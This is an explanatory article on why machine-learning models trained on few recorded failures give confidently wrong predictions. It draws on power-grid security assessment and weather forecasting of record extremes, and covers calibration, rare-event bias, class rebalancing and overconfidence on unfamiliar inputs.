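# Uncertainty estimation for models trained on rare failures in safety-critical control

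## What is a rare failure in grid control, and what does a model predict about it?

Uncertainty estimation is the part of statistics and machine learning concerned with how far a prediction can be trusted. A weather service provides such an estimate when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain rather than just "dry". These estimates are especially important in safety-critical control, where a wrong prediction can black out a city or wreck a machine. They are also hardest to make there, because well-run hazardous systems seldom fail. Years of operation produce a large record of normal conditions and only a handful of failures, and a model trained on that record can assign near-certainty to its predictions in exactly the conditions where they are wrong.

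Power grids are a good place to study the problem. Grid engineers use written definitions of an insecure condition, and they can run a slow but trusted calculation to determine whether a given condition meets them. Anyone who doubts a model's confident answer can check it against that calculation, if there is time.

### How a control room keeps a grid secure

A grid's operating state is its combination of demand, generation and network configuration at a given moment. Operators worry more about what a sudden loss would do to the grid than about its present state. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids, defines a contingency in its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) as the unexpected failure or outage of a component, such as a generator, a transmission line or a circuit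 breaker. A grid of N components satisfies the N-1 rule if it would stay within its limits after losing any one of them.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) turns this idea into law. A grid is in the normal state only if it would stay within its security limits after any contingency on an official list, once operators have taken remedial action. If voltages and flows are within limits now but one listed contingency would break a limit even after remedial action, the grid is in the alert state, even though nothing has failed.

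In North America, NERC requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment is performed at least once every 30 minutes. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes this assessment as a human judgement that draws on two programs. A state estimator reconstructs the present voltages and power flows from measurements, and a contingency analysis examines possible equipment losses.

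Contingency analysis of this kind usually solves the power flow equations, which give the voltages and flows at which the grid would settle after a loss. Solving them once is quick, but a grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses and 499,500 possible pairs. Jolotia and Pareek (2026) note in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* that the standard solvers are reliable but require more computation as the number of cases grows.

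The power flow equations also don't show whether the grid would ever reach the new settled condition. Generators on an alternating-current grid rotate in step. During a short circuit, nearby generators cannot deliver their power and speed up, and if the fault lasts too long, they fall out of step with the rest. Transient stability means the generators stay in step after such a disturbance. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the critical clearing time, which is the longest fault from which the system still returns to synchronous operation. If the critical clearing time is 80 milliseconds and the protection equipment needs 100 milliseconds to disconnect the faulted line, the fault would make the grid unstable.

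Engineers find the answer by time-domain simulation, which solves the grid's differential and algebraic equations in small time steps after a simulated fault. Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026), in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, simulate ten seconds and then compute a stability index from Δ, the largest angle in degrees that opens up between any two generators:

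TSI = (360 − Δ) / (360 + Δ)

A positive index is labelled "stable". The index is 0.6 when Δ is 90° and about −0.33 when Δ is 720°, which means one machine has slipped two full turns against another.

Each run in their study takes about 0.2 seconds, so simulating 22 faults in each of 120,000 states takes 2.64 million runs and about 147 hours of processor time. The test network has only 68 buses (nodes where lines, generators and loads meet). On a large grid, Cerar and colleagues note, a full screen of contingencies can take longer than the operating state stays current. Operators also can't simply look up last month's results, because the grid may not have been in the same configuration then. In seven months of hourly records from ELES, the Slovenian grid operator, the same researchers found 1,785 distinct switching configurations, and 1,049 of them appeared only once.

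### How rare is rare?

The base rate is the share of failures among all the states met in operation, and it depends heavily on what one counts as a failure. Cerar and colleagues call an operating state unsafe if any of its simulated faults has a critical clearing time below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 200 milliseconds, 62% of the 4,393 ELES states are unsafe. At 150 milliseconds the share is 15%, and at 100 it is zero, so seven months of real operation contain no examples of failure at the strictest threshold for a model to learn from. Cerar and colleagues caution that these shares reflect the threshold and the set of simulated faults, and do not measure how safely ELES runs its grid.

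The choice of fault matters as much. Across the 22 faults that Arowolo and colleagues simulated, the unstable share ran from 1% to 91%. They drew demand from a wide artificial range, up to 50% above or below nominal, so these figures are not operating base rates either. The share of failures in a simulated training database depends on how its builders sampled cases, and it may differ from the share a control room would see.

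### What the model predicts

A surrogate model is a learned model that replaces the simulation, taking in measurements and returning a label, a margin or a clearing time within a fraction of a second. *Graph-Based Dynamic Activity Prediction for Real-Time Power System Applications* (2026) distinguishes between surrogates that classify stability using measurements taken after a fault and those that estimate it using the state before a fault. Post-fault models serve automatic emergency controls, which have very little time to act. Pre-fault models, the main concern here, run minutes to hours ahead, while operators can still change the generation schedule.

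A pre-fault model estimates whether the grid would remain stable if a given fault occurred. It does not forecast that a failure will happen, so Cerar and colleagues call the task "conditional rather than predictive". Serious faults are rare, and the operating states that cannot withstand a particular fault may also be a small share of all operating states. The model's training data and errors concern this second kind of rarity, and "base rate" refers to it from here on. If the model misses an unstable state, the mistake usually does no harm and goes unnoticed in daily operation, because on most days the fault does not occur.

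### What learned models do on grids today

The clearest deployed use is forecasting. ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools that forecast the charge held in batteries and the consumption of large flexible loads, from two hours to a week ahead. They average the results of seven regression models, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather conditions. The paper describes another tool, which detects anomalies in market prices, as deployed in one place and under development in another.

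ERCOT lists faster security studies only as a potential use of machine learning. Its present calculation is slow enough that staff must limit the scope of real-time studies, and ERCOT thinks machine learning may allow a broader range. It also lists as only a potential use language models that would recommend actions in an emergency, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

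Tools that advise operators are now at the prototype and trial stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, showed several in March in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). One answers questions about grid alarms and now suggests basic actions. Another sets up and runs grid studies after an engineer approves their scope. Its design includes an agent for contingency analysis, and the slides mark the agent for transient stability as "future". Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission also funds tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

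Learned screening of contingencies is widely researched but has so far seen only modest use in practice. Arowolo and colleagues write that operators prefer to train one classifier per listed fault, but that poor generalization to changed network layouts hinders adoption. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) proposes a control-room dashboard of possible contingencies to complement traditional offline studies. Automatic control is further off. ERCOT mentions reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, for tasks such as frequency control, but only in a table of possible uses across the industry. None of these documents describes a learned controller with authority over a transmission grid.

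Grid foundation models are the newest line of research. Developers train one model on many networks and loading conditions, hoping it will work on networks it was not trained on. For example, the software that accompanies *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025) hides some of the quantities in a grid state, trains a model to fill them in, and penalizes answers that violate the balance of power. *PhyPro-FM* (2026) applies the approach to contingency analysis and aims to handle large batches of cases in which one or two components are lost.

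Jolotia and Pareek tested three released models of this type, with mixed results. On a grid from its own training set, LUMINA set generator outputs five times more accurately than the usual linear approximation. Another model, GridSFM, still returned answers when the researchers raised demand 10% past the point at which any valid solution exists, and in 40% of the cases a standard solver could not turn its answer into a working power flow. Nothing in the output distinguished these answers from the good ones. When used as direct predictors, the models return a single answer with no error estimate, so Jolotia and Pareek call the failures silent.

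### An invented example

Later sections return to this invented example. Suppose a grid has 100,000 possible operating states, and 500 of them (0.5%) become unstable after a given fault. Engineers pick 500 states at random, simulate the fault in each and train a model on the results. Their training set contains 2.5 unstable states on average. It contains two or fewer more than half the time, and none about 8% of the time (0.995^500).

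Say the engineers were fairly lucky, and the trained model gives these outputs over all 100,000 states:

| Group | Number of states | Model's probability of instability | True outcome after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected failures | 300 | 0.99 | unstable |
| Missed failures | 200 | 0.001 | unstable |
| Stable states | 99,500 | 0.001 | stable |

If any probability above 0.5 raises an alarm, the model is wrong in 200 cases out of 100,000, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A model that always predicted "stable" would have an accuracy of 99.5%. The detection rate, the share of failures that the model flags, is 60%, and the miss rate is 40%. The false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, is zero. An operator who checked every alarm would find them all correct and might well trust the model when it raises no alarm too.

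Two methods tested by Arowolo and colleagues each missed more than 40% of the unstable states for the fault that left only 1% of states unstable. The researchers gave both methods 1,200 simulated states, which would contain about a dozen unstable ones on average. TabPFN, an existing general-purpose model for tabular data that they used without retraining, found 58.9% of the unstable states in the test set. The other method, from earlier work on grid security assessment, found 3.1%.

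### Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its prediction. The invented model's confidence is 0.99 when it raises an alarm and 0.999 when it misses a failure by predicting "stable", so it is more confident in its misses than in its correct alarms.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 1,000 grid states a 10% probability of instability and about 100 of them prove unstable in simulation, it is well calibrated for that group. In the invented example, all 300 states at 0.99 prove unstable, which is close to the stated probability. With good calibration, the 99,700 states at 0.001 would include about 100 failures, but they include 200, so the model understates their risk by half. The gap is still just a tenth of a percentage point, and the expected calibration error,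 a standard summary, is only about 0.001. If the model instead reported 0.002 for every one of those states, it would be almost perfectly calibrated there but would still miss the same 200 failures, because calibration describes groups of predictions and this group mixes dangerous states with safe ones.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Cerar and colleagues point out that the grid state recorded before a fault does not determine where the fault will occur, because the load-flow variables do not include weather, vegetation or equipment failure. For example, another million records of voltages and flows would not reduce the uncertainty about where lightning will strike next.

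Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more of the right data would reduce it. Suppose an evening combines heavy exports, little wind and a line out for maintenance, and no training example resembles it. The training data doesn't show whether the grid would survive a given fault that evening, but a simulation would. Washington State University's *AGI Workshop on Power Systems Research Needs and AI/ML Innovation* called for methods that characterize different classes of uncertainty, so that operators can tailor their response. For example, operators can hold reserves against lightning and run a simulation when the model lacks data about a grid state.

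The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. Arowolo and colleagues treat stability as a deterministic function of the pre-fault state and a full description of the fault, including its duration. On that assumption, all uncertainty about the label is epistemic. If the inputs omit the duration, two cases with identical inputs can end differently, and more data of the same kind will not resolve that uncertainty. Their simulation also introduces error because it represents every load as a constant impedance, and more runs of the same simulator would not correct this simplification.

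The 200 missed failures in the invented example are epistemic errors if we treat the simulation as the truth. Simulating any one of them would take only 0.2 seconds. But the model gives them the same 0.001 as the 99,500 stable states, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a simulation would send none of them. Simulating all 99,700 would take about five and a half hours of processor time for this one fault.

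## Why are models trained on few failures confidently wrong?

The invented model gave 200 unstable states a 0.001 probability of instability, the same as it gave the stable ones. Several mechanisms can produce errors like these. Some depend on how few failures the training set contains, while another can occur when a state is unlike anything in that set. Engineers can also introduce a distortion when they rebalance the training data to compensate for the shortage of failures.

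### Small samples put the boundary in the wrong place

Logistic regression is among the simplest models that output a probability, and statisticians understand its errors well. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds a constant called the intercept, and converts the total score s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a score of −6.9 means 0.001. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

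*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) shows that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. Their data on wars contained 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. Their explanation also applies to a grid. Suppose instability becomes more likely as the flow on a certain line rises. Thousands of stable states give a fairly precise estimate of the highest flow at which the grid can remain stable. Five unstable states give a much poorer estimate of the lowest flow at which it can become unstable, because the lowest flow among those five is almost certainly higher than the true minimum. The fitted boundary depends on both estimates, so it lies at too high a flow.

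For a special case with one input and a known coefficient, King and Zeng derive a rough formula for the error in the intercept:

bias ≈ (p̄ − 0.5) / (n p̄ (1 − p̄))

Here n is the number of records and p̄ is the average probability of failure. When failures are rare, the bias is close to −1 divided by twice the expected number of failures. The invented training set of 500 states has 2.5 expected failures, so the bias is about −0.20, and a true probability of 0.5% is estimated as 0.41%. With 25 failures the bias shrinks to −0.02, whether the training set has 5,000 records or 500,000, so adding more stable records barely reduces it.

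Another error arises after fitting, because standard software computes the probability from the best-guess coefficients as if they were exact. The true score might be higher or lower, and for a rare event the effects of those two possibilities don't cancel out. A score of −4.6 gives a probability of 1.0%. A score one unit higher gives 2.7%, and a score one unit lower gives 0.4%. The average of those two is about 1.5%, which is higher than the 1.0% computed from the best guess alone.

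King and Zeng correct both errors. They estimate the bias in the coefficients with an extra weighted regression and subtract it. Then they add a term to the resulting probability p:

C = (0.5 − p) × p × (1 − p) × v

Here v is the variance of the state's score. If p is 0.01 and v is 1, the term is about 0.005, and adding it to p gives the same 1.5%. Because v tends to be larger for states farther from most of the training data, unfamiliar states get the largest correction relative to p.

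In King and Zeng's simulations with 1,000 records and 1.1% events, the standard and corrected probabilities differed by about 3 percentage points at the input value where they differed most. With 20,000 records and 0.15% events, the gap was still 1.8 points. These results assume that the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs. King and Zeng expect bigger effects in models with more parameters, such as neural networks.

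However, the correction is too small to explain the invented model's misses. Even with v = 4, it would raise a predicted probability of 0.001 only to about 0.003. If a model assigns 0.001 to a state that is certain to become unstable, a slightly misplaced intercept explains little of the error.

One such problem appears when the inputs perfectly separate the recorded failures from everything else, which happens easily when there are few failures. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, because larger coefficients always fit the data a little better. David Firth's method adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. King and Zeng found that it almost always agreed with their own correction to within half a percent. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison points out that Firth's method takes almost no extra computing time and suggests that one could make a case for always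 using it.

### Overfitting falls mostly on the rare class

Neural networks have the same problem with separated data. In *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) explain that a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still reduce its training loss by multiplying all its scores by a number greater than 1. Continued training eventually drives its confidence toward 100%, on new inputs as well as on the training data.

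They also prove that there is a data distribution on which a small training set makes this worse. One linear classifier trains on n examples and another on 30n. Both become almost certain about every possible input. With high probability, the classifier with more data is always right, and the other has an error rate of at least 1/(20n). The proof relies on features so rare that the smaller set probably lacks them. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Zhao and colleagues cut the training images from 500 per class to 50. The network became more overconfident, mainly because its accuracy dropped.

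When the researchers corrupted 30% of the labels, the network instead became underconfident, because training stopped before it could fit them all. Labels from a time-domain simulation contain little random noise of this kind, so surrogate models for grids are probably more at risk of overconfidence.

None of this explains why the rare class is harmed more than the common one. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) offers an explanation based on an idealized dataset. Each case has d inputs. Rare cases scatter around a point μ and common cases around the opposite point −μ, both with the same round, bell-shaped spread. A linear classifier can only separate them with a flat boundary.

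The analysis mainly covers the support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training case on either side. That distance is the margin, κ. Logistic regression trained long enough on separable data ends up with a boundary in the same direction.

Take the score of each case and count it as positive on the correct side of the boundary. In the limit of many cases and many inputs, the scores follow these rules:

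- new rare case: ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ + G
- new common case: ρ‖μ‖ − β₀ + G
- training case of either class: the same expression, or κ if that is larger

G is random noise from a standard normal distribution, β₀ is the intercept, and ρ measures how well the learned direction matches the true one, with 1 being a perfect match. No training score falls below the margin κ. Cases that would otherwise have landed near the boundary or on the wrong side of it score exactly κ, so the model makes no errors on the training data.

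The classifier does this by exploiting accidental patterns in the inputs. In theory, the average squared shift across all training cases cannot exceed (1 − ρ²) × d/n, a limit that Lyu and colleagues call a shared "overfitting budget". In their simulation of 10,000 cases with 4,000 inputs and a 15% rare class, the limit is at most 0.4. Shifting every rare case by one unit adds 0.15 to the average, compared with 0.85 for every common case. Because shifting the rare class uses much less of the budget, the classifier moves the boundary toward that class and pushes its training scores across. In the simulation, more than half of the scores in the rare class's bell curve ended up at the margin.

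New cases get no such push. Suppose, for illustration, that ρ‖μ‖ is 1 and β₀ is −0.8. New rare cases then have an average score of 0.2, and the classifier misses 42% of them. New common cases average 1.8, and only 3.6% cause false alarms. An engineer who checked only the training data would see perfect accuracy on both classes.

Lyu and colleagues found the same truncated scores in real data on gene activity, photographs and film reviews. For the photographs and reviews, they took the features from an existing neural network and retrained only its last layer. The reviews were the most imbalanced, with the rare class making up 2% of 6,377 examples.

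A common remedy, margin rebalancing, gives the rare class a wider margin than the common class. In the invented numbers, the best rebalancing would move β₀ to zero and make both error rates 16%. This would be a big improvement for the rare class, but at a base rate of 0.5% it would also produce about 37 false alarms for every detected failure.

Rebalancing changes only the intercept, so it slides the boundary back and forth without turning it. Lyu and colleagues work out when that is enough for very large d and a very small rare share π. Their conditions come down to the number of inputs per recorded failure, d/(nπ), compared with ‖μ‖, which is half the distance between the two class centres:

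| Inputs per recorded failure | What happens on new cases |
|---|---|
| Far below ‖μ‖² | The ordinary boundary already detects nearly all failures |
| Between ‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖⁴ | The ordinary boundary misses nearly all failures, and a suitably shifted one detects nearly all |
| Far above ‖μ‖⁴ | No shift does better than guessing |

A grid model can easily have many inputs per failure. Four measurements at each of 68 buses would make 272 inputs, or about 23 for each unstable state in a training set with a dozen of them. Many grid measurements are correlated, so the effective number of inputs is lower, but probably not low enough to remove the problem.

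Even the best rebalancing does not fix the probabilities. In simulations with 1,000 cases and 500 inputs, calibration worsened as the rare class shrank, and the model increasingly overstated that class's probability. Lyu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the probabilities grows with imbalance in this setting, but they show the growth in calibration error only by simulation.

Their proofs cover linear classifiers with two classes, mostly on bell-shaped data. They apply to the last layer of a neural network if the earlier layers stay fixed. A network trained from scratch also learns its features from the imbalanced data, a case the researchers leave for future work.

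### Confidence can grow with distance from the data

So far the new cases have come from the same population as the training cases. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines inputs that are nothing like the training data. A ReLU network is a neural network built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. It divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and its scores within each region are straight-line functions of the inputs.

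Any straight path away from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions. There, each class's score changes at a constant rate along the path, so the class with the fastest-growing score eventually leads, and its lead over the others keeps growing. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every direction the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. They assume that no two classes' scores have exactly the same slope in that region, and they argue that an ordinary trained network would almost never violate this.

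A one-input example shows how this could go wrong on a grid. Suppose a region imports power over a long line, and the training data cover local wind output from 0 to 2 GW. More wind means less import, so the grid becomes more stable over this range. A tiny ReLU network learns this score for "stable", where x is the wind output:

s = −1 + 2 × max(0, x)

Suppose also that above 5 GW the region exports so much power over the same line that a fault would make the grid unstable. The network has no data about this.

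| Wind output | Score | Probability of "stable" | Probability with scores halved | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW (edge of the data) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 | stable |
| 4 GW | 7 | 0.9991 | 0.971 | stable |
| 6 GW | 11 | 0.99998 | 0.996 | unstable |

The network is most confident in the one row where it is wrong. Halving the scores is an example of temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence that divides all of a network's scores by a constant. This lowers every probability in the table, but confidence still rises with distance. Rejecting low-confidence predictions wouldn't help either, because the 6 GW state would be the last one rejected.

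Some other models don't behave like this. A radial basis function (RBF) network adds up bumps centred on the training points, and each bump fades to nothing with distance. Far from all of them, the scores of all classes approach zero and the probabilities become equal. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K, where K is the number of classes, once the squared distance r² to the nearest training point satisfies:

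r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln( α / ln(1 + Kε) )

Here γ sets how quickly the bumps fade, and α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, the model gives each class a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 for a state 2.5 units from the nearest training point. In a grid where 0.5% of states are unstable, a probability near 50% would at least stand out.

For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues tried changing the training instead. In their first method, half of every training batch consists of noise images, and the network has to give all classes equal probability on them. Their stronger method also searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and trains on that. They compared both with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and measured the average confidence on other kinds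 of images:

| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

The stronger method works very well on noise and fairly well on house numbers, without reducing accuracy. But it doesn't help with photographs of unfamiliar objects, which look much like the training photographs. This is discouraging for grids, where an unfamiliar operating state can be an unusual combination of voltages and flows that each look ordinary.

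The theorem is also limited to inputs that can grow without bound, which real voltages and flows can't. In practice, it matters how much an input must grow before the network becomes confident. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Because the factor depends so much on the data and the network, we can't use these experiments to determine where overconfidence starts on a particular grid.

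### Balancing the data distorts the probabilities

Engineers often balance the classes before training so that missed failures count for more. Undersampling discards common cases at random until the two classes are the same size. Oversampling repeats rare cases, and a variant called SMOTE creates new ones by interpolating between similar rare cases. Reweighting keeps the data as they are but gives errors on rare cases more weight. All of these methods make the model flag more failures at the usual threshold of 0.5, but they also make it predict probabilities as if half of all grid states were unstable.

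King and Zeng give a formula, known as prior correction, that converts the result back to the real base rate:

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

Here τ is the true base rate and ȳ is the share of failures in the training sample. If the sample is half failures and the true base rate is 0.5%, the expression in square brackets is 199, so the correction divides the odds by 199. An output of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing 9 by 199 gives odds of 0.045, or a probability of instability of about 0.043 (1 in 23). The uncorrected output would have to exceed 0.995 before the true probability passed one half.

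The formula needs a good value for τ, which may be hard to get for a grid. If the true base rate were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the same output of 0.90 would correspond to a corrected probability of 0.009. The formula also assumes that the engineers sampled at random within each class. King and Zeng warn that if a study took its liver cancer patients from a hospital and its healthy subjects from the general population, the two groups would differ in how readily they seek medical care as well as in their health. Simulated grid databases have a similar weakness if their builders choose extreme demand levels to find more unstable states. The sample then differs from real operation in more than its share of failures, and changing the intercept can't correct the other differences.

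King and Zeng's alternative is to weight each failure by τ/ȳ and each non-failure by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) during fitting (here, 0.01 and 1.99). These weights restore the true proportions, which the reweighting described earlier removes. The method works better than prior correction when the model has the wrong form, but the usual formula for standard errors then gives badly wrong results.

King and Zeng recommend sampling by outcome when data are expensive, provided the researcher applies such corrections. The researcher can keep every failure and only a small random sample of the non-failures, and lose little precision. They seldom see a reason to collect more than two to five times as many non-failures as failures.

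The problem arises when people balance the data but don't correct the model's probabilities afterwards. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm for logistic regression in 24 simulated scenarios with event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, comparing models trained with and without undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. None of the three methods systematically improved the models' ability to rank events above non-events. Undersampling often made it worse because it discards data.

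All three badly inflated the probabilities. At a 1% event rate, making the probabilities right on average would have required lowering the log odds by at least 4.5 in the median run. Prior correction gives a similar figure, because balancing a 1% class multiplies the odds by 99, and the natural log of 99 is 4.6. A patient with a true risk of 1% would get a reported risk of nearly 50%.

People balance their data because models trained on the original data can miss rare events. At a 1% event rate and a threshold of 0.5, these models typically detected none. But van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that lowering the threshold to the event rate improved detection about as much as balancing did. They saw the same with real data on ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. A standard model detected 31% of the malignant tumours at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 or balancing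 the data raised that to between 69% and 75%, and these approaches gave similar numbers of false alarms. Lowering the threshold does not change the predicted probabilities. After balancing, refitting only the intercept on the original data repaired the average probability, except in one scenario where undersampling left about 25 events for 24 inputs.

This fits the theory of Lyu and colleagues, in which rebalancing a linear classifier only shifts its intercept. Lowering the threshold has the same effect on which cases the classifier flags.

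There is less evidence for more complex models. van den Goorbergh and colleagues did not test neural networks or event rates below 1%, though they expected the distortion to appear there too. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026) summarizes later medical studies with mixed findings. In one, resampling appeared to improve how some machine-learning methods ranked cases but often left them predicting too many events. In another, oversampling that preserved the variety of the rare cases improved the detection of rare deaths. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* (2026) also reports that moving the threshold can sometimes match the gains from resampling. Balancing may change which features a neural network learns, so lowering the threshold may not be an equal substitute.

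Lowering the threshold is worth trying first, but it helps only when the model scores failures higher than safe states. The invented model doesn't, so any threshold low enough to catch the failures it missed would flag every state on the grid.

### Why one probability is not enough

A model can assign two operating states the same 0.001 probability of instability for different reasons. The first state resembles 10,000 simulated states in the training set, of which 10 became unstable. The second resembles none of them, and its score is low only because the model is extrapolating far along a trend it learned from other states. An operator can rely on the first probability but should ignore the second. The output doesn't distinguish them, because the model gives both states a score of −6.9 and discards all other information about how it computed that score.

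Better calibration would not solve this. Imagine an ideal model that averages the predictions of every explanation consistent with its training data. For each of two further states, it gives a probability of 0.04 that a fault would make the grid unstable. In the first, 4% of faults last long enough to cause instability, but the model's inputs don't include the fault's duration. In the second, the training data contains nothing similar, and 4% of the plausible explanations imply that any fault would cause instability. Both probabilities are correct given the model's data and inputs, but the uncertainty is aleatoric in the first state and epistemic in the second, so only the second is worth simulating.

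To tell such states apart, an operator needs a second number besides the probability, such as how much predictions for the state vary across several models trained on the same data.

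## What happens when a kind of failure is missing from the training data?

Training data can lack a kind of failure in three ways. It may contain only weaker versions of the failure, such as overloads at 40 GW of demand but none at 45 GW. It may contain every condition that contributes to the failure, but never all of them together. Or it may contain nothing related, because the failure has a mechanism that engineers haven't seen before or didn't include in their simulator.

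The best experiments on unseen strengths and combinations come from weather forecasting, where researchers have decades of global data and can retrain a model after removing chosen events from the training data.

### A known failure at an unseen strength

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They retrained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

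The researchers built five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They tested the networks on the 20 storms from 2018–2023 that count as Category 5, the highest category, because their ERA5 pressure was below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

| Training set | Removed from the 1979–2015 data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
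| Random | A random quarter of the samples, none with a strong storm | About the same as with the full set |
| No strong storms | The quarter of samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, roughly Category 3–5 | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in one basin (two sets) | The same kind of sample, but only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic | In that basin, pressure falls well below 970 hPa for many storms |

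The random set shows that the poor forecasts in the third row do not come from having less data.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran each of the five networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per training set. With the full or random set, almost all the forecasts had Lee reaching Category 5. With no strong storms in training, all of them had Lee weakening at first, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. A forecaster using these would have expected a Category 3 storm, and the disagreement among the forecasts would not have warned of anything stronger.

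The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the problem either. The networks trained without strong storms scored as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms.

Removing strong storms from only one basin harmed the forecasts much less. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and they matched the full networks on three of the 13, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other oceans. Strong mid-latitude storms, which stayed in every training set and reach equally low pressures, did not help in the same way. Condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts drive mid-latitude storms, so the relationship between pressure and wind differs. The networks needed examples with similar physics, not just similar pressures.

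Giving rare cases more weight, a common remedy, does nothing when the training data contains none. Adding physical constraints, another common remedy, may not help much either. Networks trained with strong storms forecast them far better than networks trained without them, even though both violated the normal balance between pressure and wind about as badly near the centre of a cyclone. Sun and colleagues conclude that the poor forecasts were caused mainly by the missing examples rather than the missing balance. They tested only one model and one kind of extreme, but they expect similar models to share the problem.

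Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several existing AI models, without retraining them, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They counted a record when a location was hotter, colder or windier than it had been at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These totals count every map cell and time separately, so one heat wave contributes many records.

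Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES forecast record-breaking events better at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. They also predicted too few records, and they tended to make errors on the same events, so comparing the AI models with each other would have been a weak check for errors.

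*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), disputes what this comparison shows. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested are trained to minimize squared error, so the single forecast each one gives is an average of possible outcomes. If a model correctly learns that tomorrow has a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 37°C, its best single forecast is 38°C. If 42°C then occurs, the forecast looks four degrees too low even though the model had the probabilities right. HRES instead simulates one possible future, which sometimes includes the extreme.

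Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent a range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Of all heat records, 39–45% were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The AI ensembles' probabilities were also well calibrated for records. Their advantage was smaller against measurements from weather stations, where about half of the records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

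Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down to compensate for predictions that were not extreme enough, and HRES still separated records from non-records better than GraphCast, one of the AI models. But they only predicted that probabilistic models would have similar trouble, and Wessel and colleagues' data on heat do not support that prediction. Those data cover one variable in one year, and the physics ensemble predicted records better at some lead times when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth. They also say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

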